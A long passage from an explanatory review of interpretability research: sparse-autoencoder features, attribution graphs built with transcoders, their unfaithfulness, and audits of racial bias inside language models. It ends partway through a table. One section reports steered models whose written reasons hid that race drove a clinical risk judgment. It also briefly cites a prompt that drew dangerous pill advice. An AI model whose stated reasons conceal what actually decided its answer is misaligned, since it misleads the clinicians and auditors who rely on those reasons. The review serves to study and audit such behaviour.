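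A feature passes Liu and Deng's test of token meaning if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors, and its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. On average across layers, 24% of features passed in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B. These shares depend heavily on the thresholds. Liu and Deng set each threshold at the median for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. At that layer, exactly half the features meet each of the three criteria, so at most half can pass the test.

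The pattern across layers is less sensitive to the choice of thresholds. In the Gemma models, more features pass in early and late layers than in middle ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share that passes on output tokens rises from almost zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last, while features in early layers pass on input tokens instead. A feature that fails the test can still be meaningful, since one that tracks sarcasm, for example, might not favour any particular tokens.

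To check the predictions, Liu and Deng set 100 passing features per layer to zero, each on the prompt that activated it most, and measured the change in the logit of the feature's top token. For comparison, they did the same to a feature that had failed the test but was active at the same position and had a similar size. The passing feature had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for passing features, compared with 0.02–0.13 for the controls. A large difference is unsurprising, because the passing features had been chosen for pushing towards particular tokens. The experiment also shows that later layers don't cancel that push, but it doesn't show how much the features matter on ordinary prompts, where they are less active.

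Some features affect which positions the model copies information from. An attention module consists of several *heads*, each of which computes a *query* and a *key* for every token position, compares the query with the keys of earlier positions, and copies information from the positions that match best. A feature can change the query at its position, so that the head copies from different positions, or change the key, so that later positions copy from it more. Liu and Deng used the weights to find features that should strongly affect queries or keys in the next layer. Ablating these features changed the attention more than ablating matched controls did, in 93–100% of pairs for queries and 88–98% for keys.

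A label based on example texts would miss this role. It might describe a feature as "commas in lists" when the feature's main effect is to direct attention to the start of the list. Liu and Deng tested only the attention heads in the next layer, so features may have other roles that nobody has labelled.

### Splitting and absorption

All these tests assume that a feature is a sensible unit to name. The training loss doesn't guarantee this, because it rewards only accurate reconstruction and low total activity.

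One result is *absorption*, a cause of low sensitivity in which a general feature is inactive whenever a more specific one is active. Suppose the activation for a text about algebra is the sum of a "mathematics" direction and an "algebra" direction, at right angles and each with strength 1. Using two features adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the activity that the loss penalises. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions rebuilds the same activation with a strength of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Training therefore favours an "algebra" feature that includes the mathematics direction, and a "mathematics" feature active on all mathematics except algebra. The second feature will be labelled "mathematics" because all of its example passages are mathematical, and the exception won't show up in them.

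*Splitting* happens when several features share one concept. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) trace some splitting to concepts that don't fit on a single direction. In the language model Mistral-7B, the months form a ring in calendar order, and moving an activation around the ring changes which month the model predicts. A ring needs two dimensions and each SAE feature provides only one, so it takes more than one feature to represent the ring.

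To see the cost, suppose only one feature may be active at a time and the reconstruction must be within 10% of every point on a circle. Feature activity can't be negative, so each feature covers points up to about 5.7 degrees on either side of its direction, and the whole circle takes 32 features. If two features may be active together, three directions 120 degrees apart are enough. More generally, Dalili and Mahdavi prove that for a concept that needs $d$ dimensions, with at most $k < d$ features active at once, the number of features $N$ satisfies

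$$N \ge C \left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k},$$

where $t$ is the size of the activation, $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error and $C$ doesn't depend on the error.

The incentive to split remains even when more features can be active. With three directions, a point of size $t$ midway between two of them needs a strength of $t$ from each, for a total of $2t$. A new feature pointing directly at it would need only $t$, so adding one lowers the penalty. In Mistral-7B, 12 features made the largest contributions to the months. A label such as "March and April" may be accurate for one of them, but it doesn't show that the model treats the months as a cycle.

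Dalili and Mahdavi's alternative learns groups of directions and applies sparsity to whole groups. Two groups accounted for most of the activity on month names. On GPT-2, the method reduced absorption compared with an SAE of the same size but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

### Would another training run find the same features?

If a feature belongs to the model, training a second SAE should find it again. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* by training SAEs on different amounts of data and comparing each with a reference SAE trained on activations from 500 million tokens. They paired each SAE's features one to one with the reference's, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as recovered only if both methods chose the same partner and both similarities exceeded 0.7.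 The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B. The ReLU SAEs use the loss described earlier, while the BatchTopK SAEs keep only the strongest activations instead of penalising activity.

| Training tokens | Features recovered, BatchTopK | Features recovered, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Other measures of quality converged much sooner. With 25 million tokens, the SAEs reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference did, and scores for automatic labels didn't consistently improve with more data. So a dictionary can have accurate reconstructions and high-scoring labels even though most of its features would change with more training data. Looser matches between features are little evidence that they represent the same concept. For example, one pair with a similarity of about 0.5 had the labels "words related to medical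 topics" and "mathematical expressions, code snippets".

Even these figures may overstate the agreement between runs. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the feature has the same index number in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely unless both runs began with the same random weights, and runs with different starting weights would probably agree less.

The features that change between training runs are often the less important ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs that differed in their random starting points. Stable features contributed most to rebuilding activations and preserving the model's predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare patterns in the surface form of text, but as groups they covered similar regions of the activation space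 in every run. Two SAEs can describe the same plane with different pairs of axes, in which case only the plane is a finding about the model. It's worth training a second SAE to see whether a feature reappears before basing a conclusion on it.

### Known and unknown concepts

Despite these problems, Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are useful for discovering unknown concepts. They base this on a division in the published results, where the negative ones involve concepts that researchers chose in advance. In one study they review, classifiers that used SAE features did no better than classifiers that used the model's activations directly across 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. In another, with 500 concepts, four simpler methods beat the SAE at detection, and prompting and fine-tuning both beat it at steering. After such results, Google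 DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority.

Peng and colleagues find this unsurprising, because an SAE loses some of the information in the activations, and language models are already trained to follow instructions, so prompting for a concept works well. But nobody can build a classifier or write a prompt for a concept that nobody has thought of. The same researchers had earlier used an SAE to study what makes people click on news headlines. They picked the features that best predicted clicks, labelled them and treated the labels as hypotheses. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using topic models, and human raters found them more helpful.

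An unreliable feature does less harm when researchers use it to suggest a hypothesis than when they use it in a detector or a steering method, which has to keep relying on it. Once a feature has suggested that surprise attracts clicks, for example, researchers can label which headlines express surprise, test the hypothesis on those labels, and stop using the feature.

Peng and colleagues also consider two objections. Some researchers think the most important problems, such as steering, involve known concepts, so success at discovery is no reason to put more work into SAEs. Peng and colleagues reply that auditing, medicine and the social sciences raise many questions where nobody knows the relevant concepts in advance. Others think the division is too sharp, since SAEs have recently done better at steering when researchers choose the features more carefully. Peng and colleagues accept that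 SAEs may become useful there too.

Their argument is convincing for concepts that the dictionary reveals. Checking afterwards can expose a false lead, but it can't recover a concept that the dictionary missed, split across a dozen weak features or hid through absorption. If an auditor finds no feature for the applicant's neighbourhood in a lending model's dictionary, the model may still be using the neighbourhood, so the auditor should also test the address directly as an input.

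## Tracing one output through internal features

A label describes one internal feature, but an output depends on many features acting in sequence. Given the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas might activate features for Texas, which then make "Austin" more likely. An *attribution graph* diagrams these steps for one output on one prompt, so it is a local explanation. Much recent work builds on the method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They applied it to a small 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024.

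### Replacing the MLPs

MLPs are hard to trace through because many neurons are polysemantic. Each neuron also applies a nonlinear function to its total input, so the effect of one feature on another depends on what else is active. Transcoders avoid this problem by approximating the MLP's output as a sum of the outputs of a small number of active features.

An ordinary transcoder imitates a single MLP. Ameisen and colleagues use a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. At layer $\ell$ it computes

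$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream, $a^\ell$ lists how active each feature is, and $\hat y^\ell$ is the reconstruction of the MLP's real output $y^\ell$. JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. Training minimises

$$\sum_\ell \|\hat y^\ell - y^\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell, i} \tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell\|\,a_i^\ell\big),$$

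where $W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell$ is all of feature $i$'s output vectors joined end to end, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants. As with a sparse autoencoder, the first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards having few active features.

The main benefit of a cross-layer transcoder is shorter graphs. Models often amplify the same information over many layers, and separate transcoders for each layer represent it again every time. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders produced a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to features in the first layer.

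The largest cross-layer transcoder for the small model had 10 million features, with 88 active per token and an average reconstruction error of 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token and an average error of 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder takes about 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip, for a model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion.

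Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*. The small model's replacement predicted the same top token as the original 50% of the time. The test excluded easy tokens by using only those that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

### Fitting the replacement to one prompt

A replacement that disagrees with the original model half the time can't explain a particular output, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it for each prompt. They run the original model, record the gap between each MLP's output and the transcoder's reconstruction of it, and add that gap back as a constant. The resulting *local replacement model* exactly matches the original's activations and output on that prompt. This match isn't evidence that the explanation is right, because the corrections guarantee it no matter how bad the transcoder is.

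They also freeze the attention pattern and normalisation at their values from the prompt. The attention pattern determines how much information each position takes from each earlier one, and normalisation rescales the residual stream before it enters each module.

Freezing makes the interactions between features linear. For example, a simplified normalisation step might divide a vector by its length. The vector (3, 4) has length 5, so the step turns it into (0.6, 0.8). If the divisor stays at 5, each part of the input contributes separately to the result, and the contributions add up exactly. But if the input changes to (4, 4), the frozen step gives 0.8 for the first entry, while the real one gives 0.71 because the length has changed. Attention patterns also shift when the input changes. The frozen model is therefore exact only for the prompt it came from.

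### Computing the edges

The graph has four kinds of node: the prompt's tokens, the active features, the reconstruction errors and the possible output tokens. An edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(d_s^{\,\ell}\big)^{\!\top} J_\ell\; e_t.$$

The source's activity is $a_s$, and the virtual weight $w_{s \to t}$ is the amount that one unit of that activity adds to the target's input. The source writes a vector $d_s^{\,\ell}$ at layer $\ell$, and the matrix $J_\ell$ carries it through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads to the target's layer and position. The weight is the overlap between the resulting vector and the target's encoder direction $e_t$. Only the part of the weight that passes through attention changes from prompt to prompt.

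A feature's total input is the sum of the edges into it. Suppose a feature that promotes "DAG" receives +3 from a "Digital" feature, +1 from an "in an acronym" feature, −0.5 from a third feature and +0.5 from an error node. Its total input is 4, so it is active if its threshold is 1.5. The graph predicts that removing "Digital" would lower the total to 1 and switch the feature off.

### The National Digital Analytics Group

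Ameisen and colleagues gave the small model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it continued with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model can't simply have memorised the acronym.

The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word activate features that promote its first letter in the right position. These activate features for "say DA_" and "say DAG", which raise the logit of the final token. Other features detect that the text is in an acronym and that the N is already there. "National" has very little influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects where the attention heads attend, which the graph doesn't show because the attention patterns are frozen.

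The published diagram is much simpler than the graph. For example, three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the first letter matters for this prompt, and all three have positive edges to the same later features, so the researchers merged them into one box, called a *supernode*. They grouped features by hand and also wrote most of the labels themselves, because they found human labels more reliable.

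To test the diagram, the researchers set each group's activity in the original model to the negative of its normal value. Suppressing "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_", as expected from the diagram. Suppressing "say _A" hardly changed the output until they suppressed it five times as strongly. That group contains one feature, while "say D_" contains six, so how important a group appears in such a test depends partly on how many features the researchers put in it.

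### Pruning and scoring a graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, then $A^2$ gives the strength of all two-step paths, $A^3$ that of three-step paths, and

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

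gives each node's total influence on every other. By default, they keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, which removes about nine nodes in ten.

Two scores measure how much of the computation runs through labelled features instead of error nodes. The *replacement score* is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens. The *completeness score* is the average share of each node's immediate inputs that doesn't come from errors, with more weight given to influential nodes.

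Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and that feature gets half of its input from the prompt and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The completeness score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / 1.8 = 0.67. Completeness is higher because it counts the link between the feature and the output in full, even though half of the feature's input is unexplained.

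After pruning, deleted nodes count as errors. For another acronym prompt, the trade-off was as follows.

| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 55 nodes to 236 raises the score by 0.17 but more than quadruples the number of nodes to read. The diagrams in papers are smaller still. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not score them, because the diagrams leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features for "this is a maths problem".

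Cross-layer transcoders have much higher replacement scores than separate transcoders for each layer. On one prompt, the cross-layer version scored 0.61 and the separate ones scored 0.37, although completeness was nearly equal at 0.80 and 0.78. The cross-layer version's shorter paths probably explain most of the difference. If errors supply a fifth of the input at every step, a two-step path keeps 64% of the influence and a four-step path keeps 41%.

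### Testing a graph on the original model

A graph describes the local replacement model, so any conclusions drawn from it about the original model are hypotheses. In one of the clearest tests, Haiku answered "36+59=" through two parallel routes, one for the last digit and one for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit route and left the other mostly intact. Haiku then answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91.

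Some of the agreement in these tests comes from how the researchers run them. They freeze attention during the test, so if the graph shows feature A feeding directly into feature B, suppressing A is almost certain to weaken B. Only the effects on features after B and on the output are informative, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. They also typically tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect, which makes the effects look stronger than they would if the range had been chosen in advance.

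Their broader tests are less open to this kind of selection. For 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graphs and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graphs assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72. They also made the same small changes to the original model and the local replacement. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. They diverged further with each layer, especially in magnitude, so a graph is more reliable for short chains than long ones.

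### Error nodes

An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and nobody can label it, so the trace stops there. When Haiku refused a malware request that was written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes. The graph showed features for refusal but couldn't show what had activated them. An auditor most needs an explanation for unusual prompts, which are also the least like the transcoder's training data.

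Making the replacement's output more accurate doesn't necessarily raise its replacement score. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, 2025) reports on attempts by several laboratories to reproduce and extend the method. One team fine-tuned GPT-2's transcoders to match the model's output probabilities. The gap in probabilities fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

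Low reconstruction error isn't a reliable guide to how well a replacement preserves the model's predictions either. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons in each MLP of Gemma 3 4B and trained a linear correction for their combined output. This reconstructed the activations much less accurately than transcoders did, yet kept the model's predictions closer to the original. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs therefore seems to have little effect on the model's behaviour.

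### Why the model attended to a position

Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original attribution graph shows an edge from the first "Sally" to the output. This edge explains almost nothing, because the graph freezes the attention pattern and so can't show why the model copied from that position rather than another.

Four months after the original paper, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added a way to explain the pattern. If the residual stream at each position is a sum of features, the score a head gets from comparing a query with a key splits into pairs of features:

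$$\text{score}(q, k) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} f_i(q)\, f_j(k)\;\, d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j \;+\; \text{bias and error terms}.$$

Here $f_i(q)$ is the activity of feature $i$ at the query position, $f_j(k)$ is the activity of feature $j$ at the key position, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key weights. They also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge, so that a researcher knows which heads to examine.

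In the "Sally" example, the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" in only those heads' keys, the model predicted generic aunts' names instead. They had to edit 3–10% of all heads to get this effect, apparently because other heads compensate.

The method also produced an unexpected result. When Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend to "banana" if the stated colour fits, and others attend to it if the colour doesn't fit. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in these heads' queries changed the answer from yes to no. Haiku doesn't appear to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with the claim.

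The extension has drawbacks. With 100 active features at each of two positions, one head's score has 10,000 feature pairs. To track individual heads, Kamath and colleagues used SAEs on the residual stream instead of transcoders, so the edges through MLPs are no longer linear. The pairs explain the score for one position, but a head's attention also depends on the scores for the other positions. Error nodes can still block the trace. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, they found that heads attend to "correct answer" features on 1945, but errors obscured much of how the model had worked out that 1945 was correct.

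### Inactive features

An output can also depend on a feature being off. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar people or questions suppress them. When the model invents facts about somebody, it may be because something wrongly suppressed the "can't answer" features. A standard graph won't show this, because it includes only active features.

Ameisen and colleagues found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and examining features active in at least one set. This works when someone can think of a suitable contrasting prompt. Adding every inactive feature to the graph would mean searching tens of millions of features. Lindsey and colleagues still listed the problem as open in 2025, and none of the later methods described here solves it.

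### The right answer by another route

The most serious worry is that the replacement model reproduces the original model's activations through different computations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a graph explains the replacement model, and explains the original only if the replacement is faithful to it.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how this can happen. The original model takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, computing each one separately as $\text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$. A transcoder trained to imitate it on random lists learned this correctly. When 5% of the training data was instead a single repeated list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, the transcoder learned a new feature just for that list, because training penalises one active feature less than three.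 It had memorised a list that the original model does not treat specially.

The outputs still match on the training data, but they respond differently to small changes in the input. If the first number rises from 1 to 1.1, the original model raises only the first output, while the memorised feature raises all three. Olah therefore added a penalty for differences between the two models' *Jacobians*, which record how each output responds to a small change in each input. This removed the memorised feature but slightly distorted some of the others. Olah presents the result as preliminary and warns that a transcoder might learn to get around the penalty.

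Cross-layer transcoders can also reproduce a network's outputs while misrepresenting the steps that produce them. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) demonstrates this with a hand-built network. The network's first layer computes whether $a$ differs from $b$ and whether $c$ differs from $d$, and its second layer checks whether both are true. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output perfectly without using any second-layer features. It had learned a table of answers in the first layer and written them straight to the second, so anyone reading its graph would wrongly conclude that the network answers in one step.

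The training loss encourages the use of one feature that writes to several layers instead of a separate feature for each layer. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers, the combined length is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, while two separate features would have a total length of 2. Ignoring the tanh, the single feature therefore incurs a smaller penalty, and the difference grows with the number of layers.

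Lange and colleagues found signs of the same shortcut in real models. In GPT-2, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while separate transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the influence in cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers.

The two kinds of transcoder can also give different explanations of the same output. Gemma-2-2B correctly predicts "sell" as the next word in a passage of the MIT License, a standard software licence. The cross-layer graph suggests pure memorisation. The separate transcoders show features that promote present-tense verbs in lists, working alongside some memorised content. These features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling" in the MIT License and shifted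 predictions in a made-up licence towards participles such as "publishing" and "printing". These results support the separate transcoders' explanation, but nobody knows the true mechanism, and Lange and colleagues concede that the cross-layer explanation could be right here.

A transcoder that skips steps can also raise the replacement score, because shorter paths collect fewer errors, so a high score may come from the same shortcut that makes a graph misleading. A sensible check is to build a graph with each kind of transcoder and distrust any step that appears in only one. Lange and colleagues suggest penalizing each layer's output separately, but a reader who tried a version of this on Qwen 3 reported little difference in how the activity was spread across layers.

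Another check, from Shabalin and Piotrowski, is whether a feature matches a single neuron. In the later layers of the transcoders they studied, these *neuron features* often accounted for about half of all feature activity. At one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of only about 0.3 to the MLP's, where 1 would be a perfect match. The neuron features alone also scored about 0.3, and the other features together scored about 0.05. This comparison covers only responses to small changes, but it suggests that features without a matching neuron reveal little about how the MLP computes its output.

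Neurons can't fully replace transcoder features. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase 76% of the time, while neurons almost never were.

### Grouping and labelling nodes automatically

Annotating one graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini describe each feature from example texts and then sort the descriptions into groups. This cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with 585 features.

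The system was tested on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, where the model has to identify a state or country before naming its capital. It found a group of features for that intermediate step in 97 cases. In two of the other three, the features were in the graph but the system missed them, and in the third they weren't in the graph. Suppressing the group made the correct answer less likely, and doubling the group's activity made that answer more likely.

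GPT-5 mini's input also included the question and the model's top answers, so it could have produced "Texas" without using the features. It was instructed to base the names on the descriptions, and the suppression results show that the groups matter. A stricter test would give it features from an unrelated prompt and check whether it still reports "Texas". The system did worse on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to capture the known steps.

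A feature's description is based on other texts, so it may have little to do with the feature's role on this prompt. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead groups units by what they do across a set of related prompts. For each unit, it calculates how much each prompt token contributes to the unit's activity, using gradient times input, and how much the unit contributes to each likely output. It combines the similarity scores for these two profiles with a harmonic mean, so two units count as similar only if both profiles match. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1, for example, give 0.18, while an ordinary average would give 0.5. An algorithm then forms the groups, and a language model describes them.

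ADAG's descriptions predicted the input profiles of eight hand-made groups about as well as a human expert's did, with average correlations of 0.77 for ADAG and 0.78 for the expert. They predicted effects on the output better than the expert's did, at 0.81 against 0.65. The comparison favours ADAG because the researchers used the best of 20 descriptions its language model wrote for each group.

Changing the groups also clearly affected the model's output. In the Dallas example, Llama 3.1 8B gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting the "Dallas Texas" group to zero lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Arora and colleagues also studied a prompt that got the model to give dangerous advice about pills 28% of the time. Zeroing one group of 13 neurons, which responded to the word "pills" and apparently triggered a safety warning, raised that rate to 88%. The share of incoherent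 answers also rose from 5% to 21%, so the edit affected more than the warning.

Automatic annotation also lets researchers search for surprising behaviour. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia sentences, had a language model pick out ten, and judged two of them interesting. In one, features about rivers were active before Gemma completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", although the text hadn't mentioned water. Gemma went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River", which suggests it was already representing the river. The yield was low, but the search took very little human time.

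### Applying the method to other models

Once a transcoder exists, making a graph is quick. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that it takes from a few seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter version. Lindsey and colleagues reported that people had already made over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia.

Researchers have also changed what the graph explains. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces back from a linear probe, which detects a concept in the activations, instead of from an output token. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) builds graphs of only the differences between a base model and a version trained to reason.

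Researchers have also applied the method to models that read or generate images. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses it on a version of Gemma 3 that reads images, with human experts picking out the final circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) adapts it to FLUX.1, an image generator that starts from noise and refines it in steps. Each DifFRACT graph explains one feature at one position and one step, so explaining a whole picture would take a very large number of graphs.

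The method requires a model's weights and activations, so outside researchers can use it only on open models. Many of the strongest open models are now mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many small MLPs. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against transcoders with fewer than four times as many features as the MLP has neurons, and conclude that this rules transcoders out in practice for mixtures of experts. Neurons may work better in these models because the models have so many of them. In one such model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, the best neuron was most active on the right two-word phrase 20% of the time.

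## Explaining subgroups with internal features

An attribution graph explains one output on one prompt. An auditor who wants to know how a lending model treats a group of applicants needs an explanation that holds across many prompts. The auditor can name the groups in advance and compare what happens inside the model for each. Or an algorithm can group cases that the model seems to process in the same way, and the auditor can then work out what the cases in each group have in common.

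### Mortgage applications that differ only in a name

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, compared two groups they had defined in advance. They wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications and gave them to Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model with 48 layers. Both applications in a pair had the same credit score, income, loan and county, but one had a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with White Americans. The model had to answer A to approve or B to deny. It approved 27.27% of the applications with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. Only 22 pairs got different decisions, 12 of them in favour of the White-associated name.

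A name can still affect the model's activations without changing its decisions. To measure this, the researchers recorded the residual stream $h$ at the last token, just before the answer, and averaged the difference over all $N$ pairs:

$$\mu_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_{\ell}^{(i,\text{Black})} - h_{\ell}^{(i,\text{White})}\right).$$

The pairs differ only in the name, so $\mu_\ell$ is the average effect of the name at layer $\ell$. Its length rose from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last. Tripathy and Buckmann call this amplification, but the vector was about 1% of the size of the activations at both layer 24 and layer 46, so between those layers it grew only about as fast as the activations.

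They then steered the model by adding $\alpha\mu_\ell$ to its activations. In a sample of 100 pairs, the model had approved 32 applications with White-associated names. Pushing the activations for these applications towards the average for Black-associated names, in layers 18 to 24 with $\alpha = 40$, turned almost all of the approvals into denials. This edit was 40 times as large as the average effect of changing the name itself, which corresponds to $\alpha = 1$, and about 40% of the size of the activation. The direction can therefore change decisions when pushed far enough, but the nearly equal approval rates suggest that it hardly does so on ordinary applications.

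An edit of that size might disrupt the model regardless of its direction. As a placebo test, Tripathy and Buckmann computed the same kind of vector from pairs in which both names came from the same racial group. These vectors flipped far fewer approvals, which the researchers take as evidence that the effect depends on race and not on names in general. But the placebo vectors were also much shorter, as expected, because random differences between names mostly cancel in an average. Each edit is the vector multiplied by $\alpha$, so the placebo edits were smaller at every value of $\alpha$. A fairer test would scale the placebo vectors to the length of the real one, or compare two groups of names that differ systematically in something else, such as men's and women's names.

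Steering in other ways had little effect. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model has a hidden bias that works in only one direction. The table compares their results with what would happen if adding $\mu$ lowered the score for approval in proportion to $\alpha$ and subtracting it raised the score by the same amount.

| Applications | Steered towards | Expected if the effect is proportional | Result |
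|---|---|---|---|
| White-associated names, approved | Black average | Denials | Almost all became denials |
| Black-associated names, approved | White average | No change | Little change |
| White-associated names, denied | Black average | No change | Little change |
| Black-associated names, denied | White average | Approvals, if the push is large enough | Little change |

Three of the four results fit a proportional effect, which has no asymmetry. The last row does not, possibly because denied applicants start further from the threshold. The model denies about 73% of applications, including those with very low credit scores. Measuring how far each edit moved the model's score, instead of counting changed decisions, would settle this.

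The direction of the effect also varies between models. In Qwen2.5-14B, a Chinese open model that also approved both groups at similar rates, steering worked best on applications with Black-associated names. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering mostly made the output incoherent.

### A race-related feature in clinical notes

Tripathy and Buckmann also searched for internal features that track race. They applied SAEs at four layers and ranked the features by how much their activity differed between the two groups of names, after controlling for credit score and the other inputs. None of the top features had a meaning related to race.

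Ahsan and Wallace, who relabelled features for clinical text, did find such a feature. They took hospital discharge summaries of patients who identified as Black or white, and recorded each feature's highest activity on any token of each summary. They then trained a classifier to predict race from these numbers. In both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the most predictive feature responded to the term "African-American". For a random pair of one Black and one white patient, this feature is more active on the Black patient's summary 63% of the time in the smaller model and 72% in the larger one, compared with 50% for guessing.

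Only 4.3% of the summaries mention race. The feature was also strongly active on conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as gestational hypertension (high blood pressure in pregnancy), and on mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and prison.

To test whether the feature affects the output, Ahsan and Wallace gave the models 500 accounts of hospital stays and asked for each patient's race and whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Steering with the feature raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Steering with features for white patients changed that share by −1 and +9 points.

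The size of these effects depends on how the researchers set up the test. They used 100 other cases to choose the steering strength, based partly on how many "yes" answers each strength produced. They also had to take the features for white patients from later layers, because those in the middle layers responded to any use of the word "white", as in "white blood cell". Since the main feature also responds to prison and gunshot wounds, steering may have added an association with violence directly. That would still be a harmful link between race and violence inside the model, but it would not mean that changing only a patient's stated race has an effect of this size.

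The models also had to give reasons for their answers. A search of these reasons found no mention of race, even though changing the race-related feature had changed the answers. In one example, the steered model answered that the patient was African American and at risk, then cited stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition. A doctor reading only the reasons could not tell that race had played a part.

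### From invented patients to real notes

If a feature causes a bias, removing it should reduce the bias. Ahsan and Wallace first tested this on a simple task, in which the models invented a short description of a patient with a given condition. They set the race-related feature to zero and compared the results with those they got by telling the models to avoid stereotypes.

| Condition | Model | Black patients, no change | With the instruction | With the feature at zero |
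|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | Gemma-2-2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
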